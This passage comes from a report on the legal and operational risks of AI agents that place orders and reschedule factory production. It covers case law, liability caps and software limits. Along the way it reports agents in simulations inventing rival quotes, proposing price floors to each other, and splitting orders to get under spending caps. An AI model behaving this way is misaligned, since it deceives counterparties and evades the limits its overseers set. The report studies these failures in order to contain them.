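| Savings of 3% and deals with 68% of suppliers approached | Walmart | What the same contracts would have cost without the software |
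| Longer payment terms across thousands of suppliers | Pactum | How much longer, and what the suppliers received in return |
| More than 50 very large customers | Pactum | How many let the agent close a deal without a person |
| Up to $180 million saved by a global bank | Bain & Company | Whether the bank will achieve it, because the figure is a projection |

The label "agentic" also covers very different degrees of delegation. The bank's system guides employees through purchasing forms in a chat and fills in some of the fields. In another of Bain's examples, a tool for an agricultural company wrote a negotiation script and suggested a target price, which saved 3% to 5%. As Bain describes them, both tools mainly help a person make a purchase, so their savings are not evidence for letting an agent make purchases on its own.

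Purchasing departments can also automate a great deal without language models. In 2022, Walmart used electronic auctions for 65% of its indirect spending (what it buys for its own use rather than to resell), according to *Procurement in the Age of Automation* in MIT Sloan Management Review. In these auctions, suppliers bid against each other under fixed rules. A fair test of an agent would compare it with such an auction as well as with a human buyer.

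None of the deployments described here gives an agent control of a factory's production schedule. The risks of negotiating a discount are easier to contain, because the company can set limits in advance and a failed negotiation usually leaves the old contract in place. Walmart's experience is therefore weak support for letting an agent reschedule production.

### Wrong stock counts at Starbucks

An automated system can disrupt supplies even if it never places an order. In September 2025, Starbucks announced that its American coffee shops would use an app from NomadGo to count milk, syrups and other ingredients. Starbucks dropped the app after nine months. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, cites employees' reports that the app miscounted items or missed bottles on the shelf. The app's job was to recognise and count products, so it was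 closer to a sensor than to the agent described in the headline.

Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, said that shipments depended on the counts. If the app overcounted a product, the store received too little of it. A false record spreads through a factory's materials planning in the same way. Suppose the pump factory has 100 seals and an app counts 150. The planning software orders 50 too few, although neither the software nor the supplier has made an error. An agent that places orders perfectly would also order too few if it relied on that count.

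Starbucks also passed on favourable comments about the app from employees. It has not said how much the miscounts cost. Santiago Gallino, who teaches operations at the Wharton School, contrasts the project with Zara, which has spent more than a decade refining a radio-tag system that made its stock records more accurate. A manufacturer should measure how accurate its records are before it lets an agent act on them.

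In May 2026, a large Pizza Hut franchisee sued the chain over its AI system for managing orders. The franchisee alleges that the system let delivery workers see more of the restaurants' internal operations, and that they used this to choose orders with bigger tips and to collect several at a time, which delayed deliveries. These are one side's claims, but the problem they describe is realistic, because suppliers would also have reason to learn what an agent reveals and adjust their behaviour to it.

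### Why factories publish few incidents

Nearly all the detailed accounts of agent errors come from Andon Labs and Anthropic, which run trials to find and publish failures. Manufacturers have reasons to keep failures private. If a manufacturer reported that an agent had scheduled the wrong job, customers might doubt its delivery dates, and suppliers might learn how to exploit the agent. Its contracts with customers and software vendors may also bar it from sharing the details.

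The company may not realise that an agent caused the incident. When an agent enters an order twice, the visible results are surplus motors, overtime and a late delivery, all of which also happen without agents. To find the cause, someone has to trace these problems back to the original email, and a busy planner who has just repaired the schedule has little reason to spend a day doing so.

The damage might not appear in a company's published financial results either. Starbucks reported a 7.1% rise in comparable American sales for a quarter when its stores were using the counting app. The app's problems became public because employees talked to Reuters.

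Public databases do not fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that relies largely on news reports, so it misses a factory that quietly scraps a week's production. It does list the Stockholm café, which invites journalists in. The entry, OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), was included because of concerns about how the café's agent manages the staff, although its AI-written summary states that no direct harm has occurred.

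A simple calculation shows how little silence proves. Suppose 1,000 factories use agents with write access, each has a 5% chance of a serious error in a given year, and one such error in 50 becomes public. There would be about 50 serious errors a year, but only one public report on average. The chance of a year without any report would be

(1 − 0.05 × 0.02)^1,000 ≈ 37%

The numbers are invented, and the true error rate could be much lower. The published trials can't be used to estimate it, because their customers often tried to trick the agents and many of the models are now outdated. A manufacturer can learn more from its own records by counting how often people cancel an agent's orders, reverse its schedule changes or pay for express freight afterwards, and comparing those figures with the months before it introduced the agent.

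## Who is bound by an agent's deal and who pays for its errors

A manufacturer that finds a bad order its agent placed after the supplier has accepted it can argue that the order was never a valid contract, but this usually fails. It can instead pay the supplier and try to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent, though it rarely gets back the whole loss.

### Orders that no person has read

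The basic rule in the United States comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, as it appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two companies' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from the people who program and use the machine. An order from a computer set up to restock parts is therefore the company's own, as if a clerk had typed it.

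The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", a term that covers both a simple reorder rule and a language model. The drafters foresaw programs that might learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, so the term "AI agent" is a little misleading. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) treats software as an instrument rather than an agent, and uses an example from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. An owner trains a dog to go into town and fetch beer, and the shopkeeper bills the owner. When the dog starts fetching beer the owner didn't want, the owner still has to pay, even though a dog cannot be a legal agent.

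For the same reason, a company's private instructions to its agent are a weak defence. Suppose the pump factory tells its agent never to spend more than $5,000, and the agent orders seals for $8,000. If the supplier didn't know about the limit and had no reason to suspect an error, the supplier can probably insist on payment.

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a newer set of rules that has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) contains the text and a guide. The Model Law expressly includes systems that do not always give the same output for the same input, so it fits language models better than the American Act does.

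Under article 5, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, if the two companies have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify the user, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the pump factory rents an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, the agent's orders will normally be the factory's, not the vendor's.

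Under UNCITRAL's Article 7, an order placed by a factory's AI agent is treated as the factory's own. The article does not settle liability, and other rules determine whether the factory can get out of the order because of an error.

### Errors that undo a contract

Suppose the pump factory needs 1,000 bearing housings at $40 each, but its agent orders 10,000. The supplier accepts the order, and a planner notices the mistake two days later.

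Section 10 of the American Act was written mainly for people who make mistakes on websites. An individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 can withdraw if the website's software offered no chance to correct the entry and the individual reports the error promptly, returns the goods and has gained nothing from them. A company whose own software made the error has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

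One exception applies when two companies have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, for example that the supplier will ask for confirmation of any order above 2,000 housings. If the buyer follows the procedure, the supplier skips it, and the procedure would have exposed the error, the buyer can refuse the order. The section covers errors in transmission between the parties, so it is less clear that it would help a factory whose agent reasoned badly and sent the order it had decided on.

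The general law of mistake makes a similar distinction. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) that a mistake voids a contract only if it concerns one of the terms and the other side knows of it. A mistaken reason for agreeing to those terms is not enough. The court relied on the 1871 English case *Smith v Hughes*, in which a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats bought new ones by mistake. The trainer had to take the oats even if the farmer knew he believed they were old, unless the farmer also knew he thought the contract promised old oats.

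A more recent English case shows how strict this rule is between companies. An employee settled a claim over a ship's delay, believing the ship had finished unloading on 13 October, when it had finished on 24 October. The other side noticed the mistake and kept quiet. The judge upheld the settlement because the date was not one of its terms.

Whether the factory can escape the order for 10,000 housings may therefore depend on why the agent placed it. If the supplier sells housings in boxes of ten and the agent entered 1,000 boxes instead of 1,000 pieces, the mistake is about a term, the quantity. If a duplicated forecast led the agent to calculate that the factory needed 10,000, the order matched the calculation and the mistake is about the facts. Duplicate emails, wrong stock counts and overreactions to a backlog fall into this second group, which probably includes most of the costly errors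 an ordering agent makes.

American courts have more room to release a buyer from a mistaken deal. Under the Restatement of contract law, a buyer can sometimes get out of a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption and the supplier had reason to know of the mistake. This does not help a buyer that took on the risk of the mistake, and a supplier could argue that a company does so when it lets an agent send orders that no one has read.

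### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal

Under the law of mistake, courts consider what the other side knew, which is hard to determine when the other side was also a program. *Quoine v B2C2* is the leading decision on this point. B2C2 used a computer program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. In 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and B2C2's program sold at a fallback price that its programmer had set for times when data was short. The trades were at about 250 times the normal market rate, according to Asia Law Network. Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

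B2C2 won. Nobody on either side knew of the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known, from the writing of the program to the moment of the contract. It asked whether he had written the program to exploit other traders' mistakes, or whether anyone at B2C2 had later learned of such a mistake and left the program running to profit from it, and found neither. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the price, which was a term of the contract.

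Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal and asking each other whether they meant it. The majority refused, saying that the parties, by choosing to trade through software, had given up the chance to check the deal one last time. Lord Mance dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have let a court set a contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

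If only actual knowledge and intentions count, a supplier has a reason to let its software accept orders without anyone reading them. Lord Mance's approach would instead give the supplier a reason to check them.

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A court can trace such a program's offer to the person who wrote the rule behind it. With a language-model agent, nobody wrote the rule. The developer who trained the model knew nothing about bearing housings, and the employee who wrote the prompt did not choose the quantity. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, but left the question to judges. One suggestion during the drafting was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. On that view, the people who set an agent's goals and limits would matter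 most, together with whatever they later learned from its messages.

### What a supplier should have noticed

Article 8, an optional part of the Model Law, covers unexpected actions. Under it, the supplier cannot rely on the order for 10,000 housings if the factory could not reasonably have expected its agent to place such an order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the factory did not expect it.

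The second condition depends on what the supplier could see. A supplier that has delivered about 1,000 housings a month for years has good reason to question an order for 10,000, but a new supplier has no earlier orders to compare it with. Even to the established supplier, the order could have an innocent explanation, such as a large new customer or stockpiling before a price rise. A price 250 times the market rate is much harder to explain than a quantity ten times the usual one, so a buyer that relies on quantity alone has a weaker case.

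If a supplier's own agent accepted the order within seconds, the supplier could say that none of its staff knew anything. That should not be enough under article 8, because the test also covers what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have known.

The first condition may be harder for buyers to meet than it seems. UNCITRAL describes unpredictability as the distinguishing feature of the AI systems the article is meant for. A company that has seen its agent place a wild order in one test run out of thirty can hardly claim that it could not reasonably have expected one. As the faults of language models become better known, the condition may give less protection to companies that use them. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the factory could have expected this particular order, rather than occasional errors in general.

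Companies don't have to wait for courts or legislators. With UNCITRAL, the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, is preparing standard terms that businesses can write into their own contracts. In a working draft that the institute has not yet adopted, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". They would treat the housings differently:

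| An outcome is unexpected if it | Does the order for 10,000 qualify? |
|---|---|
| falls outside limits written in the contract | Yes, if the contract sets a lower maximum |
| is one the parties could not reasonably expect | Arguable; it depends on the agent and on what the parties agreed to use it for |
| deviates from the settings the user gave the system | Yes, if the factory had set a lower maximum in its own software |

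The first definition is the safest for both sides, because the supplier can compare the order with the contract before it cuts any metal. Under the third definition, the supplier could lose the sale because of a setting it could not see.

The draft also offers several rules for what happens after an unexpected order. In one version, the order does not bind the buyer. In another, the buyer can ask the supplier to review the order, which helps the buyer little if the supplier refuses. The strictest version releases the buyer only if it gives prompt notice. This suits manufacturing best, because each day the buyer waits, the supplier can spend more money on parts the buyer doesn't want.

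### Statements by a chatbot

An agent can also cost its company money by saying something false. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Under the policy on another page of the same website, passengers could not apply after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the refund, but the airline refused.

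Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no duty to check one page against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

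The decision about the passenger's fare does not bind higher courts, but a German appeal court has since reached a similar result. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable in 2026 for misleading statements by its website chatbot, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

A Chinese ruling seems to point the other way. A chatbot gave a man the wrong location for a university campus, insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court decided that the promise did not express legal intent and that the developer did not have to pay (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). The court treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product (Li, 2026, *Can you sue AI for lying*).

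The facts explain much of the difference. The man was using a general chatbot to look up a university, and no sensible user would expect its developer to bet on the answer. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. A purchasing agent that writes to a supplier about price and quantity is like the airline's chatbot, because its company deployed it to make such statements.

### Invented quotes

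Some agents in the simulations invented rival quotes, which raises a harder question than Air Canada's chatbot did. In the earlier example, an invented quote cost the seal supplier $300.

The tribunal in *Moffatt* listed what a claimant has to prove for negligent misrepresentation: a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Here the supplier could easily show the false statement and the loss, but not the duty of care. An airline owes its customers accurate information about its fares, but two companies negotiating over seals are each expected to look after themselves. A judge might also question whether it was reasonable for the supplier to believe the buyer's claim without seeing the quote.

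Fraud does not require a duty of care, but someone must have known the statement was false or not cared whether it was true. The factory could reply that no person there knew of the claim. That answer is weaker if a manager had read the agent's messages and left it running. The majority in *Quoine* would have held a trader responsible for knowledge gained after the programming, and a court could easily extend that idea from exploited mistakes to invented quotes.

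In many legal systems, a party can cancel a contract it agreed to because of the other side's false statement. The factory could then lose its seals just before the pump run in week 9, which may be a bigger worry than the $300.

### Price agreements between agents

Competition law is stricter than the law of misrepresentation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU treaty both prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices. European regulators can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and victims in the United States can claim three times their loss. Companies that only watch and respond to each other's prices usually break neither rule. The agents in the simulated cartels went much further and proposed price floors to each other by email.

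It is less settled whether two companies have "agreed" on anything when only their software exchanged messages. The contract rules suggest that they have, because an email from the agent counts as an email from the company. Article 10 of the Model Law also points that way, since it says a company that breaks the law cannot excuse itself solely because it used an automated system.

A company may also be at risk if its agent does not reply to a proposal to fix prices. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless it had publicly distanced itself or reported the matter. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. If a rival's agent tells a seal supplier's sales agent that both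 should quote at least $11, the outcome could depend on whether anyone at the supplier saw the message. The supplier cannot safely assume that nobody did, so its software should pass such messages to a person who can refuse in writing.

The rules apply to buyers too. If the pump factory's purchasing agent agreed with another pump maker's agent to pay no more than $9 a seal, the two companies would be fixing prices, just as suppliers do when they agree on a minimum.

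### What the software vendor pays

If the order for 10,000 housings stands, the factory will try to recover its losses from the agent's vendor. According to Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, vendors usually cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid, often a single year's subscription, and exclude consequential damages, the losses that follow from a failure rather than the lost value of the software itself. Foley & Lardner warns that this exclusion may cover surplus stock, express freight, downtime and lost production, which are the losses a purchasing or scheduling agent is most likely to cause.

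Suppose the factory can resell the 9,000 surplus housings for 60% of what it paid, and the vendor's cap is $60,000:

surplus: 9,000 × $40 = $360,000

recovered by resale: 60% × $360,000 = $216,000

loss: $360,000 − $216,000 = $144,000

left with the factory: $144,000 − $60,000 = $84,000

The factory bears $84,000 even if the vendor admits that everything was its fault. The calculation leaves out storage, transport and legal fees. Small changes to the case shift the result considerably:

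| Change to the case | Total loss | Vendor pays | Factory bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $144,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 |
| Vendor only half at fault | $144,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 |
| Vendor a quarter at fault | $144,000 | $36,000 | $108,000 |
| Contract excludes surplus stock as a consequential loss | $144,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
| Housings made to the factory's own design, resale brings 20% | $288,000 | $60,000 | $228,000 |
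| Supplier cancels the surplus for a fee of 15% | $54,000 | $54,000 | $0 |

The cap limits the vendor's payment to $60,000 whether it caused half of the loss or all of it. Its share of the blame affects the amount only below about 42%, where it would owe less than $60,000. In the last row, the factory loses nothing if the vendor is wholly at fault and the exclusion does not apply. Even if the vendor pays nothing, a cancellation leaves the factory $30,000 better off than recovering the full cap without one. Calling the supplier quickly to cancel may therefore be worth more than suing the vendor.

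Proving fault is also difficult. A bad decision could result from the model, the data, the customer's configuration or a lack of human oversight, and Foley & Lardner notes that each possibility points to a different company or department. If the agent confused boxes with pieces, the vendor will say that the factory's item record omitted the box size, and the factory will say that a competent agent would have noticed the total price.

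Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to negotiate higher caps on the vendor's liability, exceptions to the exclusion of consequential damages, protection against third-party claims, and insurance. A large manufacturer may get some of these, but a small one that subscribes online will probably have to accept the standard terms. It should then decide how much the agent may spend on the assumption that it can recover no more than the cap from the vendor.

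A vendor can defend the cap by pointing out that it has no say in how much authority the customer gives the agent. A customer that pays $60,000 a year could let the agent control $50 million of purchases, and the vendor would need to charge far more if it had to insure them all. The customer can also limit the loss more cheaply, since it sets the permissions and knows what a normal order looks like. These points justify some limit, but not a limit of one year's fees for an agent that the vendor advertises as able to work unattended.

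### New laws and the dates they apply

Three recent laws could be expected to change who pays. For most planning and purchasing errors, they change little.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly to blame. The law rules out the kind of argument Air Canada tried, but it does not make anyone liable who was not liable before, and it does not remove a liability cap from a contract between a vendor and a factory.

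The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defect even if they were not careless. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit this liability towards an injured person.

The directive does not solve the problem of vendors' caps for businesses, because it compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The pump factory is a company, and its surplus housings, idle line and late deliveries are business losses, so it gets nothing under the directive.

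If a software defect causes an agent to schedule a press to run past its inspection date and the press injures its operator, the operator could have a claim against the software's manufacturer under the directive, in addition to any rights against the employer. The operator would still have to link the injury to the defect through all the people and machines between the schedule and the press.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who make and use "high-risk" systems, with fines for breaches, but does not determine who must compensate a factory for a bad order. Most production scheduling is not high-risk, though two of the categories listed in the Act could include some of it.

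An AI system used in employment is high-risk if its purpose is to allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. An agent that decides which pump order runs on line 2 in week 9, or fills shifts from a list of who is available and qualified, does none of this. But an agent that gives urgent jobs to the people it has rated as fastest, or unpopular night shifts to those who were often late, is probably high-risk. A small change in a scheduling agent's data, such as access to output figures for each worker, can bring it into this category.

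The other category covers safety components used in operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A pump factory is not critical infrastructure, even if a waterworks buys its pumps. At the waterworks, an agent that orders spare parts would usually not be a safety component, but a system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents could be.

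Users of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using one in the workplace. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the two categories described here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery that already have to meet EU safety rules.

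| Law | Applies from | Effect on the order for 10,000 housings |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Nobody can blame the AI's autonomy; the vendor's cap remains |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | None, because the loss is a company's business loss |
| EU AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | None, because ordering parts is not a listed use |

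### Whether existing law is enough

Many lawyers think courts can apply existing law to AI agents. *Artificial acceptance*, by the British law firm Cripps, argues that an AI system has no legal identity and so can only be an instrument, and that whoever uses it accepts the risk of a tool with some autonomy. UNCITRAL also assumed that existing law could handle unexpected results, so it made article 8 optional.

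The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, took a similar view in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an agent that shops on Amazon for users. Amazon sued under laws against computer intrusion. On 4 August 2026, the court lifted a ban on the agent. It found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The court described the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", as quoted in Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026). It left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

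The ruling depended partly on the user's own browser exchanging data with Amazon. It is not about contracts, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of use. So if the pump factory's agent logs in to a supplier's ordering site that forbids automated access, the supplier may still have a claim for breach of contract, most likely against the factory.

Patel, an American lawyer, is more sceptical. *Contracting by Agent* accepts that rules on identity and authority settle much of the matter, but points out that consent is hard to locate when it is spread across settings, permissions and the agent's separate actions. A supplier may send new warranty terms with its confirmation, and the agent may carry on without comment. It is then unclear whether the factory agreed to those terms when it installed the agent, when it gave the agent access to the mailbox, or not at all. *AI Agents Are Starting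 to Act Inside the Transaction* goes further and argues that commercial law was built for human decisions. That article relies on the original ban against Perplexity, which the appeal court has since lifted, so it has lost part of its support, though the question about consent remains.

Those who think existing law is enough also disagree about how it applies. Cripps and McDermott Will & Emery treat the software as a tool. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* instead applies the law of agency to a chatbot that gave a customer an invalid discount code. On this view, the business must honour any promise it led a reasonable customer to believe the chatbot could make, a principle known as apparent authority.

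The two theories usually give the same answer, but they can differ if the supplier knows the agent's limits. Suppose the factory has written to its suppliers that its agent may not order more than $50,000 of parts at a time. Under apparent authority, the order for 10,000 housings, worth $400,000, does not bind the factory, because the supplier could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to place it. If the agent is only a tool, the order is the factory's own, and to escape it the factory has to show that the supplier should have recognised a mistake. The letter would be good evidence of that but would not settle the matter in advance. A company can avoid the debate by putting the limit into its supplier contracts instead of a letter.

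The sceptics are right about one gap in existing law, which is clear about whose order it is when an agent places one, but much less clear about what the other side should have known when both sides use software that no one can fully predict. *Quoine* does not fill this gap, because it concerned programs with fixed rules, and article 8 fills it only in countries that adopt it. Until a country does, companies there that trade through agents have to write their own rule.

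Even a clear rule helps only a party that can afford to enforce it. In one of Zhang's invented cases, a buyer's software places orders during a temporary price spike, and the invoices differ from the expected cost by 12%. The supplier insists that the order was valid, but the buyer's purchasing department disputes that the software had authority to pay so much. Under current law, the supplier has the better case because the software stayed within its programmed tolerance. But Zhang expects that small suppliers may still have to wait for their money. A supplier will hesitate to sue its largest customer over an extra $6,000 and may accept the lower price.

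## Limits and checks built into the software

A supplier can usually hold a company to an order its agent placed, and the agent's vendor seldom pays for the whole loss. The company therefore needs to catch bad orders and schedule changes before they take effect. The easiest method is to write a limit into the agent's prompt, but *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that agents may ignore or exceed it. A hard limit sits outside the model, in ordinary software that every order or schedule change must pass through.

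Limits on purchases also have to be checked before an order goes out. After each action, the monitor in *Agent Contracts* adds up what the agent has used and halts it if the total is too high. This is good enough for computing costs, where a small overrun does no harm, but it would catch an excessive purchase order only after it had been sent. The check should follow fixed rules, because a second language model checking the first would be inconsistent in the same way.

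### Spending caps and split orders

Suppose the pump factory's software rejects any order above $5,000, and the agent needs $8,000 worth of seals. After one order for the full amount is rejected, the agent may well place two orders for $4,000 each. It need not intend to evade the limit, since its goal is to get the seals and smaller orders go through. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $100 per purchase without approval and $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 each pass the first limit but total $270. Software that checks only single purchases would miss that the total exceeds the daily limit.

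A cumulative cap closes this gap by adding each order to the earlier ones, provided the software adds up the right orders. If the records list one supplier under two names, the software keeps two totals for that supplier and applies the cap to each. An order can also grow after the check. An order for 400 seals at $11 each costs $4,400 and passes, but then the supplier's confirmation adds $900 for express freight. The software should check the full amount just before sending the order, and again before the agent accepts any change.

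If a company runs several agents, one cap has to cover them all. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each spend up to $50,000 per order. The company's daily limit on exposure, the money it could not recover if it tried to undo the purchases, was $250,000. A warning of rising prices led many agents to buy at once. Every order stayed within its cap, but the total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit.

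With a shared budget, no run exceeded the limit. Before an order went out, the software reserved 52% of the order's value, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases, and rejected the order if too little budget remained. Reserving the money first also prevents two agents from spending the same balance at once. A different safeguard halted all buying once measured losses reached the limit. It worked almost as well with instant data, but when the data lagged by the length of the buying rush, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

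Caps on individual orders kept ten agents within the limit, but a thousand agents reached 48 times the limit. These results depend on invented order sizes and recovery rates, so the figures for a real factory would probably differ.

The shared budget failed when its estimates of recoverable money were wrong. In one test, the buying rush cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, and exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs even though the budget still showed room. A factory that cancels many orders at once could have the same problem, because its suppliers can't resell so many parts. Caps also let cheap mistakes through, such as $300 of seals in the wrong size. They work best against very large orders, like the panic buying that a spending cap reduced in the Beer Game.

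### Duplicates, suppliers and prices

Software can look for duplicates by comparing the order number, product, quantity and date of each new customer order with those of recent orders. It would probably catch the order for 50 pumps that the customer sent again with a corrected address, as long as both emails carried the same order number. Without a number, the software can't reliably tell a duplicate from a new order, since a customer may want another 50 pumps. It should hold a suspected duplicate until someone checks it, rather than delete it. The software can also give each outgoing order a unique number before sending it, so that the supplier's system can ignore a second copy if the agent tries again after a lost connection.

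There is little evidence for duplicate checks. Foley & Lardner lists duplicated demand data among the failures manufacturers should anticipate, but describes only a scenario.

An approved-supplier list blocks orders to companies that nobody has vetted, but it doesn't prevent orders for the wrong part or at a high price from an approved supplier. It also doesn't stop an impostor who writes in an approved supplier's name, unless the list includes bank details and the software checks each payment against them before sending it.

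*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) simulated 1,000 purchases per run, of which about 13.5% went to first-time suppliers. Software that checked only the order's value stopped every unapproved order above €50,000 but let about 129 orders per run go to new suppliers without review. Adding a supplier check reduced this to zero and sent about 134 orders per run to reviewers. Both checks caught every order they covered because the simulation assumes that checks never fail, but the results do show that a check on value gives almost no protection against the wrong supplier.

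Besanson also tested a 24-hour spending limit that slowed later purchases instead of blocking them. It cut the number of times spending exceeded the limit from 937 to 99 per run of 1,000 purchases. Slowing purchases therefore does not guarantee that spending stays within a limit. The original figure of 937 suggests that the limit was far below normal spending.

An automatic profit check compares the price of a deal with what the goods are worth to the company. It would stop most of the loss-making contracts that older models accepted in the negotiation experiments, although those experiments did not test such a check. It would not stop the deal for seals at $11.80, because the factory was willing to pay $12. The check also depends on current figures. If the price of steel rises and nobody updates the price ceiling, the check blocks orders that the factory needs.

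### Limits on schedule changes

If the software enforces the frozen window, it rejects any change an agent tries to make to the next two weeks. This prevents last-minute reshuffles but doesn't stop a bad change to week 12. It also blocks useful changes. For example, if the seals for week 9 are late, someone has to change the plan even though that week is already frozen.

The evidence on freezing comes from simulations of ordinary planning software. *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* found that freezing up to half of the planning period had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs. But Zhao and Lee (1993) found that when demand was uncertain, freezing more of the schedule made it steadier but often raised costs and worsened service. They also found that replanning less often lowered costs and improved stability and service, which is a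 reason not to let an agent replan after every email.

Outside the frozen window, a company can limit how much an agent changes. *Learning to reoptimize* (2026) builds a hard cap into the calculation, so that after a disruption the solver can change only a fixed number of the machine set-ups planned for the near future.

*SLAB* (2026) tests a softer limit in a simulated factory for building modules. A solver treated each changed step as if it added half an hour to the schedule. After a machine breakdown, it changed 6.8 steps and lengthened the schedule by 0.1%. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, without this penalty, changed 401.5 steps and lengthened the schedule by 0.2%. After another kind of disruption, the solver's schedule was 1.1% longer, while the trained scheduler added no time. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Even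 so, the trained scheduler's hundreds of changes after the breakdown were clearly unnecessary.

A daily cap on changes, like a cap per order, lets small changes add up. An agent that may move five jobs a day can move 25 by Friday, so the software should also compare each new schedule with the one from the start of the week. A limit based on lost time is better than one based on the number of changes, because some changes disrupt production less than others. In *From Production Envelopes to Executable Schedules* (2025), one method needed 763 mould changes and another 561, but the capacity lost was 4.6% and 4.1%. The first method made most of its changes at the end of the day, when they disrupted less.

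Before releasing a schedule, the software can also run a feasibility check, like the one that exposed impossible schedules in the tests of language models. The check should look for parts that arrive after work is due to start, as well as for double-booked machines. A simulation adds breakdowns and late deliveries to see which orders would still ship on time. Neither catches a schedule that breaks a rule nobody entered, such as the time a coating needs to cure.

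### A freight negotiator that cannot set prices

A company can also prevent a model from choosing any numbers. American freight brokers hire trucking companies to move their customers' goods. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes an automated broker in which a fixed formula computes every price and the language model only writes the messages.

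For each load, pricing software supplies a lowest rate, a target and a ceiling. The broker starts near the lowest rate and raises its offer over up to ten rounds:

offer = lowest rate + (round ÷ 10)^(1/β) × (target − lowest rate)

β = 3 ÷ (gap between target and lowest rate, as a percentage of the lowest rate)

The broker concedes faster when it has less to gain by holding out. Suppose the lowest rate is $2,000. If the target is $2,020, the gap is 1% and β is 3, so the broker already offers $2,016 in round 5. If the target is $2,150, the gap is 7.5% and β is 0.4, so it offers only $2,027 in round 5.

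New market data can change the target during a negotiation, and the formula might then produce a lower offer than the last one. Carriers regard a reduced offer as bad faith, so the system finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If that offer is already above the new target, the system repeats it.

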